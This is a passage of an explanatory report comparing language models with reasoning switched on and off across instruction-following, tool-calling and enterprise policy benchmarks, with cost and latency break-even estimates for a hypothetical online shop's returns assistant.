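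Models sometimes appear to consider a rule and still fail to carry it out, so forgetting the rule doesn't explain every failure. Senthil Kumar scored how closely the written reasoning matched the rule in question. For counting and structure rules, the match was closest in the 39 cases where reasoning turned a pass into a fail.

Some failures may begin before the model starts reasoning. Senthil Kumar saved a model's internal values as it read the prompt in the mode where it passed, then copied them, one component at a time, into the run where it failed. Copying at least one of the components fixed the failure in 52% of exact-form cases, compared with 31% of counting and structure cases. The reasoning setting itself apparently changes how the model processes the prompt, while the benefit for counting may depend more on the written reasoning.

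Newer models still show signs of trouble with exact form. *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of operations on individual characters, found that Qwen3.6-27B did better with reasoning off when the prompt included one example. Gemma 4 31B scored about the same with reasoning on or off on four tasks it had nearly mastered.

### Long prompts with many rules

IFEval gives each prompt only one to three constraints. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark scores, listed a top IFEval score of 95% in June 2026. On IFBench, Artificial Analysis reports a best score of 83.3%, for Grok 4.3 at medium effort. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that some of IFBench's constraints may seem contrived. Both benchmarks include only rules that a program can check.

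A company's prompt is more likely to combine rules on tone, scope, format and procedure. *The Instruction Gap* (Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed, 2026) tested such prompts for Yellow.ai, which sells customer-service software. The study used 600 business queries, each with reference material and detailed instructions for a role such as IT support agent. Another language model counted the violations.

Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 1,202 rules with reasoning off and 1,094 with it on, a 9% drop, from about 2.0 to 1.8 per answer. Reasoning also cut the share of answers with unsupported information from 8% to 3%, but the model declined to answer more often, 15% of the time instead of 11%. For a support desk, the drop in unsupported information may matter more than the small improvement in following rules.

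The choice of model made a bigger difference. Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning off, broke 731 rules, fewer than Gemini 2.5 Pro (756), o4-mini (812) or DeepSeek R1 (1,061), all of which reasoned. Only GPT-5 (660) and GPT-5 mini (700) did better. These counts are inconsistent with Tripathi and colleagues' claim that reasoning models consistently outperformed the others. Claude Sonnet 4 may have had an advantage, since it was also the judge.

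Reasoning does not clearly help models follow instructions from earlier in a conversation either. On FlagEval's 63 conversations testing this, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 92.1% to 88.5% with reasoning on. GPT-5 rose from 90.9% at minimal effort to 93.7% at high effort, a much smaller gain than on single prompts. In the DeepSeek and Qwen reasoning that FlagEval examined, the models usually recalled the original constraints but sometimes failed to apply them in the reply.

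### What a fair test would hold fixed

A company can find out whether reasoning improves instruction following on its own prompts by running the same model with reasoning on and off. The weights and the prompt should be identical in both runs. Comparing two separately trained models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and R1, mixes the effect of reasoning with that of training, and asking a model to think step by step mixes it with the effect of a changed prompt.

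Both modes should also have the same token limit, set high enough for the reasoning to finish, because a model that runs out of tokens before answering would appear to have broken every rule. If the aim is to compare the modes at equal token use, the direct mode should be able to use its spare tokens to try again or check its answer.

The test should score only the final answer. *ReasonIF* (2025) found that six open reasoning models followed instructions much worse in their reasoning than in their replies, but this doesn't matter if customers never see the reasoning. Li and colleagues counted an Italian haiku that met every requirement as a failure because the reasoning before it contained commas, so their figures may overstate how much reasoning hurts instruction following.

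Turning reasoning off doesn't always stop it. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) examines this problem in Qwen3 models and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The FlagEval researchers also saw models with reasoning turned off write extremely long chains of reasoning into their answers to word puzzles. A company should therefore compare the number of output tokens in the two modes before comparing their scores.

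## Does reasoning improve tool calling?

In April 2026 IBM recommended non-reasoning models for tool calling, and in August it wrote that models make more accurate function calls when they reason first. Both statements can be true because tool calling covers very different jobs. The online shop's model may only need to pick the return function and fill in the order number. It may also need to follow rules, such as checking an order before refunding it, or work through a long conversation with dozens of calls. Reasoning helps most in long jobs. For a single call, a few words of reasoning may be enough, and long reasoning can make a small model much worse.

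### Choosing one function

*Brief Is Better* (Qi, 2026) measured how much reasoning a small model needs for a single function call. Qi used 200 tasks from version 3 of BFCL, each with a request and two to four functions to choose from. The main model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, is a non-reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. Qi told it to think step by step, cut off its reasoning at a fixed number of tokens and then asked for the function call. In a separate run, Qi had the model make the call immediately.

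| Reasoning tokens | Correct | Invented function | Wrong function from the list | Wrong arguments | No readable call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0% | 3.0% | 30.5% | 19.5% | 3.0% |
| 32 | 64.0% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 32.0% | 0.0% |
| 64 | 58.0% | 0.5% | 3.0% | 38.5% | 0.0% |
| 128 | 51.5% | 8.5% | 10.5% | 29.0% | 0.5% |
| 256 | 25.0% | 18.0% | 28.0% | 27.5% | 1.5% |
| 512 | 22.5% | 20.0% | 32.5% | 23.5% | 1.5% |

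The improvement at 32 tokens came from choosing the right function more often. Without reasoning, the model chose correctly in 63.5% of tasks and filled in the arguments correctly in 69% of those. With 32 tokens, it chose correctly in 96% of tasks and filled in the arguments correctly in 67% of those, about the same rate as before. In one example, its reasoning included using Heron's formula to find the area of a triangle, and it then called the function named after that formula. This kind of reasoning might keep the shop's model from confusing a return with an exchange, but probably not from returning the wrong item.

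At the prices in the water-bottle example, 32 tokens of reasoning cost only about a thirtieth of a cent and take a third of a second. A limit of 16 tokens worked even better, with 71.5% of calls correct.

Two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, also did best at 32 tokens of the six limits in the table. The 7B model scored 40.5% with no reasoning, 82.5% at 32 tokens and 18.0% at 256 tokens. At the same limits, Phi-3-mini rose from 29.5% to 86.0%, then fell only to 66.5%.

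These gains may be somewhat inflated, because the scores without reasoning look low. The 7B model did worse than the 1.5B model from the same family, which suggests that the prompt for direct answers suited it badly. On 100 of the tasks, repeating the format instruction just before the call raised the 1.5B model's direct score from 41% to 48%, but it also raised the score with 32 tokens of reasoning from 63% to 75%, so brief reasoning still helped.

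### Why long reasoning did so badly

With 256 tokens of reasoning, the 1.5B model chose the wrong function from the list in 28% of tasks and invented one in another 18%. On a task about the weather at a set of coordinates, it called `photosynthesis.process`, which wasn't on the list.

Qi concludes that long reasoning steers the model towards the wrong function, but another experiment in the paper suggests that the model can still identify the right one among those available. In this experiment, software compared the probabilities that the model gave to the listed function names and used the most likely one. After 256 tokens of reasoning, this method never chose a wrong function, and it raised the 1.5B model's accuracy from 25% to 58%.

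The two Qwen models also used every token they were allowed, whether the limit was 32 or 512. Few of these tasks need 512 tokens of reasoning, so the models may have worked out the answer and then kept writing irrelevant text that disrupted the call. Phi-3-mini stopped early in 68% of tasks at the 256-token limit, which may be why its accuracy fell less. Choosing the function by probability still left the 7B model with an accuracy of only 33.5% at 256 tokens, because it filled in the arguments badly.

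All three are small models that reasoned only because the prompt told them to. Qi did not test models that developers had trained to reason, and acknowledges that those may do best with far more than 32 tokens. Like the IFEval results for non-reasoning models, the experiment is a reason to be wary of adding "think step by step" to the prompt, especially with a large token limit. It provides little evidence on whether a company should turn on reasoning in Granite 4.2 or GPT-6 Sol.

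### Naming the function first

Since the benefit came from choosing the function, Qi wrote a template that makes the model do this first. The prompt ends with the word "Function:", so the model has to continue with a name. It then lists the main arguments and writes the call. For the water bottle, the reasoning would look something like this:

```
Function: return_items
Key args: order="W1001", items=["water bottle"]
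```

The template takes at most 30 tokens. Its accuracy was 64.0% with the 1.5B model and 83.0% with the 7B model, about the same as with 32 tokens of free reasoning. No final call included an invented function, although one appeared in the "Function:" line in 0.5% to 1.5% of cases. Free reasoning with a 16-token limit was more accurate, at 71.5% and 84.5%, but a company would have to test several limits to find the best one.

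The template also did much better than forcing a valid function name after 32 tokens of free reasoning, at least for the 7B model, which got only 63.5% right with the forced name. All of the remaining errors were in the arguments. Qi attributes them to the way the software inserted the name, so that the model had to continue from text it hadn't generated. A company that uses software to restrict a model's output should therefore check the arguments as well as the names.

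### Predicting which calls need reasoning

Allowing the 1.5B model 32 tokens of reasoning corrected 60 of its direct answers but made 20 correct ones wrong. If a company could predict which answers reasoning would correct and which it would make wrong, 74% of the calls would be correct instead of 64%.

Qi tried to predict them from the model's uncertainty before it reasoned. The measure was entropy, calculated from the probability *p* that the model gave to each function:

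*entropy = −(sum of p × ln p over all the functions)*

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain which function to call, 0.20 when it gives two functions probabilities of 95% and 5%, and 0.69 when it considers them equally likely. The results don't show that reasoning helps most when the model is unsure. Average entropy was 0.51 where reasoning helped and 0.63 where it hurt, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.092). Turning reasoning on only above an entropy threshold did no better, at any threshold, than using 32 reasoning tokens every time.

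The measure uses only the first token of each function's name, and in about a quarter of the tasks at least two names began with the same token. A version that used the full names did little better. The measure also ignores the arguments, so it can show high certainty about calling the return function even when the choice of which item to return is uncertain. A brief passage of reasoning uses so few tokens that predicting whether these calls need it is hardly worth the trouble.

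### Keeping to limits on tool use

A correct call can still break a rule. The shop might require its model to look up an order before refunding it, or limit how often it can use a paid address-checking service. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CCTU*, tested nine models with reasoning on and off on 200 tasks with such rules. Each task had seven types of constraint on average, out of twelve, and the prompt was about 4,750 tokens long. The constraints fell into four groups:

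- Resources: how many rounds or tool calls the model may use.
- Behaviour: which tools it must call in order or at the same time.
- Tool definitions: which functions exist, and which arguments they require.
- Final response: its length, format and content.

After each step, a program checked for rule violations and reported them to the model. The strict score counts only tasks that a model solved without breaking any rule. The lenient score also counts tasks where it broke a rule and then corrected itself. The table shows averages over three runs.

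| Model | Strict, reasoning off | Strict, reasoning on | Lenient, reasoning off | Lenient, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 18.2% | 20.3% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 14.2% | 16.5% | 18.2% | 22.8% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 10.0% | 14.8% | 18.2% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 7.0% | 10.7% | 21.3% | 24.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6.5% | 9.0% | 17.0% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.2% | 10.5% | 19.0% | 19.3% |
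| OpenAI o3 | 8.0% | 8.2% | 11.5% | 11.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.5% | 14.8% | 34.5% | 34.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10.7% | 7.7% | 22.7% | 21.3% |

Seven of the nine models did better with reasoning, but the average gain in the strict score was only 1.4 points, or about three more tasks out of 200. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.7 points, which is within the usual variation between runs. Kimi K2.5 lost 3 points, or six tasks. OpenAI trained o3 as a reasoning model, so its two settings may not have differed much.

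The comparison probably understates what reasoning contributes. The prompts include instructions to break the task down in a section marked "THOUGHT" before calling a tool, and to review the result in a section marked "REFLECTION". A model that follows these instructions writes out reasoning even when its built-in reasoning is off. The results show what built-in reasoning adds to a prompt with these instructions, and a model that called tools directly, without writing out any reasoning, might do worse.

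Ye and colleagues blame overthinking for the results of Claude and Kimi. In one task, Claude had to find out which type of vehicle the European Parliament had voted to ban from sale starting in 2035. Its first search returned nothing because it hadn't specified a vehicle type. With reasoning off, Claude added "combustion engine", kept the other search terms and found the answer. With reasoning on, it added the vehicle type but also changed the subject from "vehicle sales" to "emissions", so the search failed again. It later restored the subject but changed the action from "ban" to "approval", and never found the answer.

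Kimi's example is weaker evidence of bad reasoning. Kimi had to find where Palestinians and Israeli police had clashed on a certain day. With reasoning off, it searched for "Israel" and then "Palestine", and learned that the clashes were at the Al-Aqsa Mosque. With reasoning on, it searched for "Jerusalem" and then "the West Bank", and ran out of permitted calls. The mosque is in Jerusalem, so Kimi's first guess was geographically correct but didn't match how the tool stored its data. The shop could have the same problem if a model tried to deduce a product name instead of using the one in the customer's message.

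Reasoning also changed which rules the models broke, much as it did on IFEval. With reasoning, GPT-5.1 stayed within the limits on particular tools more often but exceeded the limit on total calls more often. Ye and colleagues suggest that it planned its use of the restricted tools more carefully but also explored more. Software can easily enforce limits like these by refusing any call beyond the maximum. The shop's software could likewise reject a refund if the model hasn't looked up the order.

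Rejecting a call is useful only if the model then corrects itself. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected about 65% of its violations, the highest rate, while o3 corrected about 19%. Reasoning raised the rate for Claude, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus, but not for the others. In one case, Seed-2.0-Pro received an error message that required it to call two tools together. It reasoned that it had already used one of them, called the other alone and got the same error.

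### Long tasks with many calls

Errors accumulate in long tasks. If each call is right 97% of the time and mistakes are independent, a task that needs ten correct calls succeeds about 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰). If reasoning halves the error rate, the accuracy of each call rises by 1.5 points to 98.5%, and the task's success rate rises by 12 points to 86%.

*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) found that failures accumulated in conversations with one initial request and two follow-ups. The best of nine models handled 69.6% of individual requests but only 39.8% of whole conversations. If failures were independent, it would have handled about 34% of conversations (0.696³), so the failures were somewhat concentrated in the same conversations. Every model also did worse on the follow-ups than on the first request.

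*VitaBench* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2025) compared reasoning settings on much longer conversations. A model uses up to 66 tools to arrange food deliveries, restaurant visits and travel for a simulated customer, who reveals requirements gradually and may mention some only when asked. Another language model then checks the conversation against a list, and the task succeeds only if every item is satisfied. The benchmark has 300 tasks with a single type of service and 100 that combine several. The table gives average success rates over four attempts, with the three single-service categories averaged together.

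| Model | Single service, reasoning off | Single service, reasoning on | Combined services, reasoning off | Combined services, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 13.6% | 18.9% | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.1% | 24.4% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 38.1% | 42.0% | 20.0% | 22.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.8% | 42.2% | 21.3% | 23.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 43.5% | 44.1% | 21.8% | 29.0% |
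| GPT-5 (minimal and high effort) | 21.6% | 48.0% | 4.0% | 22.8% |

Five of the six models did better with reasoning on both kinds of task. GPT-5 gained far more than the others, going from one of the worst models at minimal reasoning effort to one of the best at high effort. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed.

Even with reasoning, the models were unreliable. On the combined tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in all four attempts only 6% of the time, up from 3% without reasoning. The researchers classified 76 of its failures and attributed 62% to faulty reasoning, such as losing track of times, places or several conditions at once, and only 21% to misusing a tool. That helps explain why reasoning can matter more on these tasks than in a single tool call, where the model has much less to keep track of.

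Reasoning models also needed fewer turns on average, about 61 compared with 70 for non-reasoning models. The two groups contained different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. Each turn avoided also saves the cost of processing the conversation again.

### The τ²-bench results

In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran several models with and without reasoning on a quarter of the tasks in τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark. They repeated the test with tools that sometimes failed or returned incomplete, wrong or misleading information.

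| Model | Normal tools, reasoning off | Normal tools, reasoning on | Unreliable tools, reasoning off | Unreliable tools, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 57% | 87% | 34% | 56% |
| GLM-4.5 | 62% | 70% | 42% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 74% | 75% | 48% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 69% | 41% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 73% | 48% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 58% | 31% | 31% |

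A quarter of τ²-bench is only about 70 tasks, so a difference of one or two points means little. Qwen3-Max's 30-point gain is far too large to be chance, but it is so unlike the others that its reasoning and non-reasoning versions may also differ in their training. The other models gained an average of 3.4 points with normal tools and 5.8 points with unreliable ones. Reasoning may help a model notice when a result is incomplete or makes no sense. All six models still did much worse with unreliable tools. Even with reasoning on, they scored lower than they did with normal tools and reasoning off, so making the tools reliable would help more than turning on reasoning, though only slightly more for Qwen3-Max.

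### More decisions, more benefit

Zhong, Shen and Xiong (2026) show in *AgentWebBench* how the benefit of reasoning depends on the number of decisions a model has to make. They tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on 354 web searches over documents from 100 websites and varied how the model could reach them. In the simplest version, a single search covered every site. In another, software picked the sites, and in a third, the model picked them from a list of descriptions. In the most complicated version, each site had its own AI agent, and the model had to decide which agents to ask, read their replies and ask again if necessary. The table gives the share of relevant documents that appeared in the top three results.

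| How the model reaches the documents | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| One search covers every site | 57.6% | 55.4% |
| Software picks the sites | 37.0% | 37.9% |
| The model picks the sites | 23.7% | 40.1% |
| The model questions the sites' agents | 13.3% | 39.3% |

Reasoning made little difference when the model had few decisions to make, but it nearly tripled the result when the model had to question the agents. On a separate set of 53 factual questions in the same arrangement, reasoning raised the number of correct answers from 9 to 16, though some of that gain could be chance with so few questions.

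The single search gave the best results, with or without reasoning. A company that controls its own data may therefore do better to simplify its tools than to pay for a model to reason through complicated ones. If the shop's model has to query separate systems for orders, payments and deliveries, one function that returns all three might remove much of the need for reasoning.

Reasoning helps with some parts of a conversation more than others. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of understanding long dialogues, it raised the scores of all five model families that could switch it on or off by 7.1 to 14.0 points. The gains were smallest when the model had to hold back from an action. For example, a model that reasons may remember every detail of a return but still issue the refund before the customer has confirmed.

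### Keeping earlier reasoning

In a long task, developers also have to decide whether to keep the reasoning from earlier turns in the conversation. Granite 4.2's software removes it by default to save input tokens. DeepSeek V4 Flash keeps it only when using tools.

Removing a model's earlier reasoning from the conversation can lower accuracy. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that keeping it improved results on BFCL's multi-turn conversations by about 3% to 5% for the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3. *DeepTool* (2026) found improvements on all seven of its benchmarks, which included mathematics problems that a model solves with tools. Without its earlier reasoning, a model has to work out its plan again from the tools' results, which uses more tokens and can introduce errors.

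The extra input is fairly cheap. If the shop's model makes six calls to settle a complicated return and writes 450 tokens of reasoning each time, the sixth call's input includes five earlier passages of reasoning, and the whole job uses 6,750 extra input tokens. At the water-bottle price, those tokens add 1.35 cents to the 5.4 cents the six calls would otherwise cost, or less with caching. If keeping the reasoning prevented three failures in every hundred jobs, it would save about 10 cents per job at $3.33 per failure.

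The benefit may not extend to ordinary conversation. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) tested Qwen3.8 Flash in role-played social situations, emotional support, requests for donations and bargaining. Keeping earlier reasoning improved its bargaining but lowered its average results in the other three. It also shortened the new reasoning in two settings and lengthened it in the other two. Tool results give a model fixed facts to build on, whereas a plan for persuading someone may be out of date as soon as they reply. The shop's conversations involve both, so the shop would have to test whether keeping the reasoning helps.

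### Invented and malformed calls

The small models in *Brief Is Better* invented more functions when they reasoned at length, but models trained to reason don't necessarily do the same. Zhong and colleagues compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, and found that the reasoning versions sent fewer malformed requests. The researchers think reasoning lets a model check that a request follows the required format before sending it.

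Invented functions are also among the easier mistakes to catch. The shop's software can check each call against a list of real functions, so it can reject `photosynthesis.process` before anything happens and prompt the model to try again. Ye and colleagues found that models broke the rules on tool definitions less often than other rules, and corrected those violations relatively often. A call to a real function with a plausible but wrong argument is more dangerous, because the software has no obvious reason to reject it.

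### Length, size and training

Longer tasks give reasoning more chances to help, but only if the model can sometimes complete them. On *VitaBench*, reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.1's score by 7.2 points on tasks that combined services and by less than a point on simpler ones. Qwen3-32B gained 5.3 points on the simpler tasks but only one point on the combined ones, where it nearly always failed with or without reasoning. A company using a small model may get more from splitting a long job into short ones than from turning on reasoning.

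Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since without reasoning Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than Qwen3-32B, but it gained almost nothing when reasoning was added. Training affects how a model uses its reasoning tokens. *D-CORE* (2026) examines Qwen3-8B, a model trained to reason, on BFCL's longer conversations. Compared with its work on mathematics and single calls, the model spent little of its reasoning dividing the task into steps and a great deal reconsidering what it had already written. This pattern, which the paper calls "lazy reasoning", was strongly associated with failure. The model did much better when given a suitable breakdown of the task, so a company could try listing the steps of a return in the prompt before paying for more reasoning.

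Reasoning can also help a model on one test and hurt it on another. Kimi K2.5 lost three points with reasoning in Ye and colleagues' test but gained 7.1 on *Hy-MultiTurn*. The first test strictly limits how often a model can call its tools, so each unnecessary variation on a search uses an attempt. The second depends more on remembering what people said earlier, and extra reasoning uses no tool calls.

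These experiments provide little evidence on whether reasoning helps with the simplest requests. Qi tested single calls only on small models prompted to reason, while most tests of larger reasoning models used long tasks or complicated rules. DeepSeek's results with a single search suggest that a capable model may gain little when it has only one straightforward decision to make. Testing IBM's claim that Granite 4.2 makes more accurate function calls when it reasons would require running both modes on the same single calls. The shop could do this with its past returns, checking the order number and item as well as the function name.

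## Do benchmark results hold on a company's own tasks?

A company can train a model on the same rules it will later apply, whereas benchmark makers try to keep test material out of training. After such training, reasoning may add little, at least until the rules change. Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned*, tested a Korean model for business use with 27 billion parameters. They detected no gain from reasoning on policies like those in its training, but reasoning raised accuracy by 17.3 percentage points on unfamiliar policies.

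The model reads a policy, a list of tools, notes on the session and a customer's message, then chooses one of seven actions: answer, ask for a missing fact, ask the customer to confirm, call one tool, call several, pass the case to a person, or refuse. The online shop's model makes a similar choice when a customer asks to return a water bottle. It may need to issue the refund, ask which order the customer means, or refuse because the deadline has passed.

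### Policies the model knows

Han and colleagues compared two ways of getting a decision from a model. In the first, the model reasons and then names an action in JSON, a structured text format. In the second, reasoning is off and each action has a letter. The software picks the letter the model gives the highest probability, so the output is one token.

| | Reasoning, JSON action | No reasoning, single token |
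|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 2,800 requests | 93.5% | 94.1% |
| Median output | 542 tokens | 1 token |
| Median latency | 8.89 s | 0.085 s |
| Decisions that change between restarts | 3.00% | 0.29% |

The small difference is not evidence that reasoning lowers accuracy, because the reasoning version was 0.1 points ahead on a stricter selection of 2,414 requests.

The last row compares decisions across several restarts of the server with the same model and hardware. Even though the software always took the most probable token, tiny rounding differences can change a token, and every later token builds on it. A long passage of reasoning gives these differences more chances to affect the decision. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because the two versions also differ in output format.

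For a shop with a million requests a month, a restart would change about 30,000 decisions with the first method and 2,900 with the second. Overall accuracy could stay the same while different customers got the wrong answer.

### Policies the model has never seen

Han and colleagues needed requests with reliable correct answers to test unfamiliar policies. They first asked two commercial models to label requests based on real laws and company policies, but the models often disagreed. On 348 requests meant to test whether a model should answer or call a tool, the models chose a tool call only three times.

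The researchers then worked in the opposite direction, starting from the facts and computing the answer:

1. Each scenario begins as a list of facts, such as whether the request is forbidden, whether a detail is missing and how many tools the task needs.
2. A program checks a fixed series of rules, and the first one that applies determines the correct action.
3. Other language models write the policy, session notes and customer's message from those facts, without seeing the correct action.
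4. Two more models read the text and try to recover the facts. If either gets a relevant fact wrong, the researchers discard the scenario. They also discard it if another model finds a valid reading that would make a different action correct.

The resulting 300 items include 30 pairs in which the two items differ in one condition. In one pair, a customer asks about the status of a life insurance claim. The model should look up the status if the session notes leave it blank, but answer without a lookup if the notes show that the documents are under review.

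In the first test on these items, the version that wrote JSON scored 85.3% and the single-token version 70.7%. The output format seemed to be worth almost 15 points. But the JSON version had also reasoned, and the single-token version had not. Han and colleagues therefore tested all four combinations:

| | JSON action | Single token |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 70.7% | 70.7% |
| Reasoning on | 85.3% | 88.0% |

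With reasoning off, the format made no difference to the overall score. Reasoning raised accuracy by 14.7 points with JSON and by 17.3 points with a single token (95% interval: 12.3 to 23.0). It helped even more on the pairs. With a single token, the model got both versions right in 80.0% of pairs, up from 36.7% without reasoning.

A company trying to cut costs could repeat the mistake in the first test by turning reasoning off and shortening the output at the same time. If accuracy then fell, the company might restore the longer output without fixing the problem.

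The benefit of reasoning held up when other models rewrote the scenarios, and was 21.8 points on the 248 that passed every check. But all this evidence comes from one model and one family of constructed policies. Real policies have vague wording, outdated clauses and unwritten exceptions, and reasoning may help less when the text doesn't determine an answer.

### What the extra accuracy is worth

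The break-even rule divides the extra cost of reasoning, including waiting time, by the fall in the error rate. The table uses an assumed price of $10 per million output tokens. Its first row mixes two test sets, taking tokens and latency from familiar policies and the accuracy gain from unfamiliar ones. The other two rows use Han and colleagues' timings of the model on the unfamiliar policies while it handled 16 requests at once.

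| Source of tokens and latency | Extra tokens | Extra time | Fall in error rate | Break-even, latency free | At $10 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar policies | 541 | 8.8 s | 17.3 points | $0.03 | $8.50 |
| Unfamiliar policies, single token | 254 | 3.6 s | 17.3 points | $0.015 | $3.46 |
| Unfamiliar policies, JSON | 958 | 11.9 s | 14.7 points | $0.07 | $13.60 |

These figures are rough because they use medians, and the rule requires averages. With reasoning and a single-token decision, 5% of requests took more than 41 seconds, so the average delay was probably longer than the median.

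The shop values a customer's time at $12 an hour and a mistake at $3.33. On unfamiliar policies, reasoning would pay for itself if a mistake cost more than 8 cents when the model answers with a single token, or 34 cents when it answers in JSON. Both figures are far below $3.33, so the shop should clearly use reasoning there. On familiar policies, the tokens and waiting time would cost about 3.5 cents per request, so reasoning would have to prevent one mistake in every hundred requests. The results show no sign of a gain that large.

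Han and colleagues also tried using reasoning only when the model had low confidence in its direct answer. This router scored 85.7% while using reasoning on half the requests, so it kept most of the benefit. It missed some mistakes because the model was often confident but wrong about unfamiliar policies. If reasoning takes equally long on both halves, using it on the rest would save the shop money if a mistake cost more than about 31 cents. The shop would therefore do better to use reasoning on every request until the model has learned the new policy.

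### Training as a substitute for reasoning

Han and colleagues tested whether training could replace reasoning by adding about 2,600 targeted examples to the model's training data. These included contrasting pairs for three kinds of decision: whether to answer or call a tool, whether to call a tool or ask for confirmation first, and whether a required fact is missing. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model on the same amount of randomly chosen business data. The table gives averages over three training runs of each kind, all tested on the unfamiliar policies.

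| Added training data | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.1% | 88.7% | 16.6 points |
| Targeted | 75.2% | 86.9% | 11.7 points |

Targeted training reduced the gain from reasoning by 4.9 points, so it partly replaced reasoning but did not come close to replacing it entirely. This reduction is less certain than the benefit of reasoning itself. On the rewritten scenarios, it was 3.4 points, with an interval that just included zero. Both kinds of model also scored nearly 90% with reasoning on, which may have left little room for targeted training to help. Han and colleagues estimate that such a ceiling could account for up to 3.1 of the 4.9 points.

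In a separate test without reasoning, targeted training improved two of the three kinds of decision by 17.5 and 20.0 points. It had no clear effect on the third, whether to refuse a request or pass it to a person, which the training examples did not cover. Some of the improvement may have come from the model learning to call tools more often in general, since a single tool call was the right action in 38% of the targeted examples and 11% of the random ones. The shop could use such training for decisions it makes every day, but it would have to know in advance which distinctions to teach.

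Training can also supply information that reasoning can't. In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026), a small classifier trained on 33,486 labelled support tickets sorted 87.7% of new tickets correctly, while the best prompted large language model sorted 47.7% correctly. The prompts listed the category names and at most 24 examples, but no definitions. A model can't deduce what a company files under "Miscellaneous" or "Internal Project", so the comparison mostly measures how much information each system had about the company.

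Two other studies suggest that training for factual tasks doesn't need to include written reasoning. *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-14B on insurance knowledge raised its test score by 0.9 points when the examples included written reasoning and by 3.1 when the reasoning section was empty. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) covers assigning standard codes to German tumour diagnoses. Turning on reasoning in the original Qwen3 models made them more than 100 times slower and did not improve exact accuracy. After training on this task, the models no longer reasoned even with the setting on.

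### Results on real records

Few published studies turn reasoning on and off on a company's own data. In Yellow.ai's test with business queries, described earlier, reasoning reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's rule violations by 9%. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) provides another comparison, testing whether a Qwen model could tell if patients met the entry criteria for medical trials. Two of its three datasets, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, contain records from a hospital in Boston. The paper measures performance with macro-F1, which gives each type of answer equal weight, however rare it is.

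| Dataset | Change in macro-F1 with reasoning | Latency | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrialGPT | +2.4 points | 4.3 times | 1.9 times |
| MIMIC-III | +3.0 points | 2.3 times | 1.2 times |
| MIMIC-IV | −2.9 points | 3.1 times | 1.5 times |

All three changes could be due to chance, but the kinds of errors did shift. On MIMIC-IV, the model with reasoning gave one more correct answer overall but correctly identified five fewer cases where the record contained too little information. A similar shift in the shop might lead the model to guess which bottle a customer meant instead of asking.

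Models that choose directly from a list can also fail to recognise when no option fits. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) used data from Dialpad, which makes contact-centre software, to compare models that generate an answer with decision models such as Jev, which only choose from a list. GPT-6 Luna averaged 75.6% over six classification tasks when it generated answers and 75.9% through OpenAI's decision interface, which cost slightly less. But when a customer's request matched none of the listed purposes, the decision interface recognised this only 25% of the time, compared with 57% when the model generated its answer. The customers' requests in that task were synthetic, although the call transcripts in the others were real. The study did not compare reasoning settings, so its results show only that a short,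 direct output can work well on real calls if the right answer is on the list.

Results on document tasks are also mixed. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) tests models on questions about office files, and GPT-5.5 scored between 59.1% and 59.8% at all four levels of reasoning. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of extracting data from standard forms, GPT-5 scored only about 0.01 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) on the main fields than the models it was compared with, but it used about three times as many tokens and took twice as long.

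On 100 difficult documents in *ExtractBench Pro* (2026), more reasoning helped enormously:

| Model | Effort | Documents with no errors | Cost per page | Median time per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Low | 13% | 13.9 cents | 3.6 min |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Extra high | 48% | 19.5 cents | 8.8 min |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Low | 11% | 2.6 cents | 1.8 min |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Extra high | 55% | 12.3 cents | 8.1 min |
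| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 32% | 5.5 cents | 6.9 min |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Extra high | 64% | 43.0 cents | 15.2 min |

Terra at extra high effort produced far more error-free documents than Sol at low effort, and at a lower price. All of these studies involve reading business documents, so whether a company needs reasoning depends more on how difficult its documents are than on the type of work.

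### When a company changes the model version

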